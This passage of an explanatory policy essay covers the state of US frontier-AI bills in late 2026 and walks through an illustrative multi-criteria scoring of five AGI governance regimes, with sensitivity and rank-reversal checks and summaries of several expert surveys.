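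But Bullock also thought doing nothing had become indefensible. Federal agencies need years to build technical expertise, and without a law the executive branch will improvise, as it did in June. So the same bill could help bring about competent federal regulation and also block better state regulation. The FRONTIER Act as introduced is easier to update than Anthropic's draft because officials could write detailed rules under it. A weakness is that its summary mentions a power to raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but none to lower it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less computation than that to train, as Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

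On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a version that would keep the federal framework but make it a *floor*, so that more protective state laws would survive, Broadband Breakfast reports. This change probably makes the bill better but harder to pass, at least before January. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state laws, and those limits were what Republicans got in return for the rest of the bill.

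Whether to press for a vote now depends largely on F. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should accept last summer's terms when Democrats are about to take over. On this view, failure in December could lead to a stronger law next year, so F may be higher than the worth of the bill. The new majorities make that possible but far from certain. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. That is short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto and the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring also expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Still, failure in December would leave the states free to act, which makes waiting less harmful than it would be under a law that overrode them.

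At the start of December 2026, none of these proposals had become law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the full text of the floor version had not appeared by 29 November. Obernolte hoped to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Bills that haven't passed by then lapse and have to be reintroduced. Anthropic's text was still an early private draft on 5 November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

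Ted Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, is drafting another bill on testing and audits, also with a federal floor. He wants Congress to pass a separate bill before the session ends, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the act covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The July breach, which prompted much of the demand for such a law, began during a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

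## A worked ranking of five regimes

The federal bills of 2026 are all versions of one regime, regulated private enterprise. To compare that regime with the other four, the advocate can rank all five by resemblance to the world body, then by expected results, and see where the two rankings differ. The scores, weights and chances of success in this example are made up, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own and repeat the arithmetic.

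### Counting shared features

Suppose the advocate's ideal is a world body that runs the only AGI project. The advocate lists five observable features of that body and checks which of them each regime shares.

| Feature | Coalition project | Verified halt | National project | Regulated private enterprise | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many member states | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| States control development | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
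| Binding limits on developers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A single project | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| International verification | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Some of these entries are debatable. The halt counts as having many members because other countries could sign the treaty, although its council would start with two. The coalition gets no credit for verification because it relies mainly on shared profits and the threat of lost trade to keep outsiders within its limits. The status quo scores nothing for binding limits because American state laws on frontier models mostly make companies disclose information rather than restrict what they build.

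By this count, the national project is much closer to the ideal than private enterprise. Hammerton and Patra's stricter rule, which ignores totals, gives the same result because the national project has the one feature that private enterprise shares with the ideal, plus two more of the ideal's features. But the result depends on which features are listed. If the advocate added ownership shared by people in many countries, the strict rule would again not rank the two.

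Counting the features also treats them as five separate merits. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) argues that the main dimensions of AI governance, such as how centralised it is, how strictly it is enforced and who leads it, are entangled, so some combinations work better or are easier to achieve than others. This is a reason to score whole regimes on their results instead of adding up their parts.

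### Scoring the results

The advocate settles on three ends: safety from catastrophe, dispersed power and shared benefits. For each end, the advocate scores every regime from 0 to 10. For safety, 0 means a race among careless developers and 10 means the lowest risk that any regime could achieve. For power, 0 means that one person could use the most capable AI without anyone's consent, and 10 means that nobody could use it without the consent of many independent parties. For benefits, 0 means that a tiny group keeps all the gains and 10 means that everyone gets a fair share.

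The halt scores 9 for safety because nobody builds the dangerous system, though it loses a point for the risk of secret projects. It leaves today's companies and products in place, so its other scores match those of the status quo. The coalition project can slow down when it needs to, and its members can block major decisions, but the United States would make ordinary decisions alone. Private companies under strict rules still compete with each other, which makes them less safe, but several companies and a government could each refuse to take part in an abuse of power. The national project faces less commercial pressure and keeps its secrets better, but it gives one government nearly all the power.

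Forethought expects a multinational project to have a larger lead over competitors than a US-only one, because members pool their resources, but also more bureaucracy, which could lead to incompetent decisions. It expects the coalition to have better security than private enterprise, which counts against Forethought's worry about abuses of power.

To combine the scores, the advocate gives each end a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculates

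V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃,

where each v is a score and each w its weight. An advocate who cares most about safety might use weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The halt then gets 0.7 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.9. One who cares most about dispersed power might use 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

| Regime | Safety | Dispersed power | Shared benefits | Total, safety weights | Total, power weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
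| Verified halt | 9 | 6 | 4 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| Coalition project | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Regulated private enterprise | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| National project | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Status quo | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |

Private enterprise beats the national project with either set of weights, although it resembles the ideal less. The national project is one point safer but five points worse on power and four on benefits, so it comes out ahead only if

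w₁ > 5w₂ + 4w₃.

The advocate would have to give safety more than 80% to 83% of the total weight, depending on how they divide the rest. Someone who weighted safety that heavily would have little reason to choose either of these regimes if the halt or the coalition were available.

Resemblance is a worse guide for the advocate who uses the power weights than for the one who uses the safety weights. The feature count ranks one regime above the other in nine of the ten pairs (the halt and the national project tie). The totals give the same order in seven of those nine pairs under the safety weights, but in only four under the power weights. State control and a single project cause most of the disagreement, since they can help with safety while concentrating power.

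### Dominance

One option *dominates* another if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Checking for dominance requires no weights, so it makes sense to do it early. In the table, the halt and the coalition each dominate the national project, and the halt and private enterprise each dominate the status quo. As long as every criterion has some weight, neither the national project nor the status quo can come first. The coalition can come first only if shared benefits have more than about 43% of the weight.

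Dominance is only as reliable as the scores behind it. The halt dominates the status quo partly because both score 4 on shared benefits. If the advocate thinks a halt would delay new medicines and raises the status quo's score there to 5, the halt no longer dominates it.

Eliminating the dominated regimes now would also be a mistake, because the table leaves out their chance of success. A national project that scores worse than the coalition on all three ends might still be easier to bring about. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a manual for British officials on scoring options against several criteria, warns against eliminating dominated options when the table omits something important, such as cost.

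### Adding the chance of success

Suppose the advocate with the safety weights thinks a campaign has a 10% chance of achieving the halt, a 30% chance of achieving the coalition and a 60% chance of achieving well-regulated private enterprise. If failure leaves the status quo, worth 3.7, each campaign is worth 3.7 plus the chance of success times the gain:

- Halt: 3.7 + 0.1 × 4.2 = 4.12
- Coalition: 3.7 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 4.54
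- Private enterprise: 3.7 + 0.6 × 1.8 = 4.78

This is the reverse of their order by worth. If the chance of success for private enterprise stayed the same, a campaign for the halt would be better than one for private enterprise if its own chance were above about 26%, and a campaign for the coalition would be better if its chance were above about 39%. The national project is worth only 4.8 once in place, so a campaign for it would need a 98% chance of success to match the one for private enterprise. For an advocate with the power weights, a successful campaign for the national project would do harm, because the status quo is 2.2 points better.

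The halt's figure depends heavily on what happens if the campaign for it fails. If a failed campaign left things just half a point worse than today, for example by turning one party against all AI regulation, pursuing the halt would be worth 3.67, slightly less than doing nothing.

The calculation also assumes that the scores reflect how much risk the advocate would accept. Private enterprise scores 1.8 points above the status quo and the halt scores 4.2 above it, so the advocate should be indifferent between private enterprise for certain and a gamble with a 43% chance of the halt and a 57% chance of the status quo. An advocate who would want better odds has to change the scores before using the formula. The Government Analysis Function points out that ordinary scoring doesn't measure people's attitude to risk. For decisions with serious consequences, it recommends asking them about gambles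 of this kind.

### Testing the ranking

A *sensitivity test* changes one input to see whether the ranking changes. Under the power weights, private enterprise leads the halt by 6.4 to 6.2, but it would lose that lead if the weight on safety rose from 0.2 to about 0.24 and the other two weights kept their proportions. Few people know their own values precisely enough to choose between those two safety weights. The national project's last place is much more secure, since it trails the status quo by 2.2 points.

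Private enterprise's lead over the national project is also secure under the power weights but not under the safety weights. Under the safety weights, the lead is 0.7, which is how much one point of safety adds to a regime's score, so the two tie if the advocate has underrated the national project's safety by one point.

Suppose each score is equally likely to be a point too high, a point too low or correct, independently of the others. Under the safety weights, the national project would rank above private enterprise about 20% of the time, and the coalition would rank above the halt about 5% of the time. Under the power weights, the halt would rank above private enterprise about 35% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, because an advocate who overestimates government competence will tend to overrate the halt, the coalition and the national project.

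Some changes in the facts would move a score by more than a point. The coalition's safety score of 7 depends on every major rival either joining or keeping to the project's limit on training in return for profits and access. If a major rival stayed outside and trained larger models, the coalition would be in a race while still needing the consent of six of its nine founders for major decisions. If its safety score fell to 4, its total under the safety weights would fall from 6.5 to 4.4, below both private enterprise and the national project. It would still share the same four features with the world body, so counting shared features would miss that the value of having a single project depends on whether the rival takes part.

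A supporter of the coalition could object that a safety score of 4 is too low. The national project also has rivals outside it and still scores 6, so giving the coalition a 4 means assuming that nine founders would handle a race considerably worse than one government. If the coalition also scored 6, its total would be 5.8 and it would stay ahead of private enterprise. It falls behind only when its safety score is below about 5.6. The disagreement is about how fast and how securely a coalition could work under pressure, and the history of Intelsat is only a limited guide to that. A supporter who accepts the 4 but isn't sure what the rival will do can average the two cases, weighted by their probabilities. The coalition then stays ahead of private enterprise as long as the chance that the rival stays outside is below 48%.

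The formula also needs testing. Adding up weighted scores is valid only if the rate at which people would trade one end for another doesn't depend on how much they have of a third. The Government Analysis Function suggests that when people asked for a judgement reply "it depends", this is a practical sign that the condition fails. Safety very likely fails the condition, as survival did in the earlier comparison with fairness.

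If power and benefits again count only in futures where people survive, the formula becomes

V = s × (w₁ + w₂p + w₃b),

where s is the chance of survival and p and b are the scores for power and benefits divided by 10. If each point of safety stood for a 10% chance of survival, the order under the power weights would be halt (0.58), coalition (0.43), private enterprise (0.37), national project (0.22) and status quo (0.19). Private enterprise drops from first place to third. Under the safety weights, the national project would edge ahead of private enterprise, by 0.456 to 0.450.

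Those survival chances are very pessimistic, since they give private enterprise only 50%. If the chance were 50% at a safety score of 0 and rose by five percentage points for each additional point of safety, private enterprise would again be clearly ahead of the national project under both sets of weights, though the halt would still come first. So the advocate who cares most about power has to decide how likely a catastrophe is before choosing between the halt and private enterprise, because a safety score of 5 out of 10 doesn't specify that probability.

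### Rank reversal

The scores so far use a scale that the advocate fixed before looking at the options. Many people instead score the worst option on each criterion 0 and the best 1, and place the rest in between. This can cause *rank reversal*, in which adding or removing one option changes the order of the others.

Suppose an advocate rescales the scores in this way, with weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for power and 0.2 for benefits. The national project comes last, so dropping it and repeating the calculation may seem harmless.

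| Regime | With the national project | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified halt | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Coalition project | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Regulated private enterprise | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Status quo | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| National project | 0.25 | – |

Removing the national project from the table moves private enterprise from third to first, although none of the remaining regimes has changed. Its removal narrows the range of scores for dispersed power from 2–7 to 5–7, so a one-point difference in dispersed power now counts for two and a half times as much.

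*Algorithmic Detection of Rank Reversals, Transitivity Violations, and Decomposition Inconsistencies* (Borda, Cabral and colleagues, 2025) describes five types of reversal and provides software to detect them. One of its tests makes a losing option worse and checks that the winner stays the same. The rescaled ranking fails this test too. Once the national project is removed, lowering only the status quo's score for power from 6 to 2 puts the halt back in first place.

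Researchers have found rank reversals in several widely used methods, including TOPSIS, which ranks options by how close they are to an ideal point and how far they are from the worst one. The ideal point combines the best score on each criterion, here 9, 7 and 6. If private enterprise were removed from the list, the best score on the second criterion would fall from 7 to 6, and every other regime's distance from the ideal would have to be recalculated. An advocate who used TOPSIS would still be ranking regimes by their resemblance to an ideal, and that ideal would depend on which regimes were available.

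One remedy is to keep the fixed scale, on which removing the national project changes nothing. The other is *swing weighting*, which *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* calls the critical element of the method. It weights each criterion by how much the step from the worst option to the best one matters, instead of how important the criterion sounds. Removing the national project shrinks the steps in power and benefits, so the advocate should cut those weights in proportion. This restores the original order of halt, coalition and private enterprise.

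A new option can change a ranking for a good reason. If a US-only project became a serious possibility, America's allies might become more willing to join a coalition, which would raise the coalition's chance of success. The advocate would then have learned something about the world, which isn't the case when rescaling alone reverses the ranking.

### False precision

The campaign values of 4.12, 4.54 and 4.78 are less precise than they look, because they depend on estimated probabilities. If the chance of achieving private enterprise were 45% instead of 60%, its campaign would be worth 4.51, and the coalition, at 4.54, would lead. Few forecasters could reliably tell a 45% chance from a 60% chance. The advocate would do better to publish rounded figures and list the pairs that swap ranks when an input changes slightly.

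The zero point is also arbitrary, so only the differences between totals are meaningful. A total of 7.9 for the halt and 3.7 for the status quo doesn't make the halt twice as good, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

When public money is at stake, British officials may use this kind of scoring to narrow a long list, but they have to compare the shortlisted options by their costs and benefits or their cost-effectiveness. The Treasury also rejects "simple scoring and weighting", in which people assign numbers without a shared understanding of what they mean. The made-up scores here come close to that. To improve on them, the advocate would need evidence for each score, such as how long each kind of regime takes to halt a training run.

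### Expert ratings of AGI governance

When evidence is scarce, the advocate might ask experts. In November and December 2023, the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, ran a *Delphi* survey on AGI governance, in which participants could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Its later publication, *Future AI* (2026), describes this as a survey of 335 people from 65 countries. The original report, *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), says that 338 people signed in, 229 answered at least one question, and between 179 and 190 rated each of five governance models for effectiveness.

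| Model | High or very high | Low or very low | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 51% | 20% | 3.4 |
| UN agency for AGI, sharing some functions with other UN bodies and the World Trade Organization | 47% | 24% | 3.3 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 25% | 3.3 |
| Most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 36% | 3.1 |
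| UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% | 3.2 |

The Millennium Project ordered the models by the first column. The other two columns come from the number of people who chose each answer. Ranking by average rating swaps the last two models, because the supervised chip centres had many more opponents. The figures in the first column span ten percentage points. Even with a random sample of this size, chance alone could move each figure by about seven points either way, and this sample wasn't random, since the organisation recruited people through its own network.

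The survey had no questions about four of the five regimes in the example: a national project, regulated private companies, a halt and the status quo. The supervised chip centres are closest to the fifth, the coalition, but they would give every member country equal access, whereas the coalition gives the United States a majority.

"Effectiveness" also mixed questions that the advocate needs to keep apart. Some respondents wrote that decentralised AGI would happen anyway, which is a forecast. Another objected that nobody would be accountable without owners, which is a value judgement. One critic of the chip centres feared that countries outside the treaty would build unregulated AGI, the same problem that lowers the coalition's score when a rival stays out. A single rating can't show which reason lay behind it. The comments are more useful than the percentages because they identify facts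 that would change a score.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round survey, conducted in early 2025, of 24 American experts on 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts found voluntary safety standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may act the least promising. These results count less against strict regulation, and against the regimes stricter than it, than they first appear to, because the experts were judging feasibility as well as desirability and became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. The survey also predates the White House's change of course on AI risks by more than a year, so its estimates of what is feasible may already be out of date.

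*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 European survey of 29 experts, who judged separately how desirable and how probable various policies were. They tended not to expect the policies they wanted, such as a greater role for citizens. They also agreed that whether European rules stay useful will depend more on enforcement than on the rules' technical details or scope. The panel was small and included hardly anyone from industry. The survey was designed to bring out disagreements rather than produce a consensus, and it doesn't supply a ranking. Its two questions correspond to the advocate's worth and chance of success, and the answers show that calling a policy "promising" or "effective" can obscure the difference between the two.

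Other surveys bear only on the regimes' chances, not their worth. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports on 362 responses that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collected between April and June 2026. More than 80% of respondents expected AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035, where full coherence meant that all major countries follow common rules with enforcement. This is a reason to keep the chances for the halt and the coalition low. More than 70% also thought that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, so an advocate who expects one might raise those chances. Most respondents who gave a location were in North America, and many knew more about international relations than about AI.

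*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi survey of 272 experts, asked how severe different risks are and who is vulnerable to them. It didn't ask which remedies work or are feasible, so its results could help an advocate decide how much weight to give safety but can't show which regime is safer. The experts disagreed more than usual about misaligned AI and the centralisation of power, for which there is no past record of how often things go wrong. Safety and power are the two ends that decide most of the example's ranking, so the advocate could test a wide range of scores for both instead of averaging the experts' answers, which would hide their disagreement.
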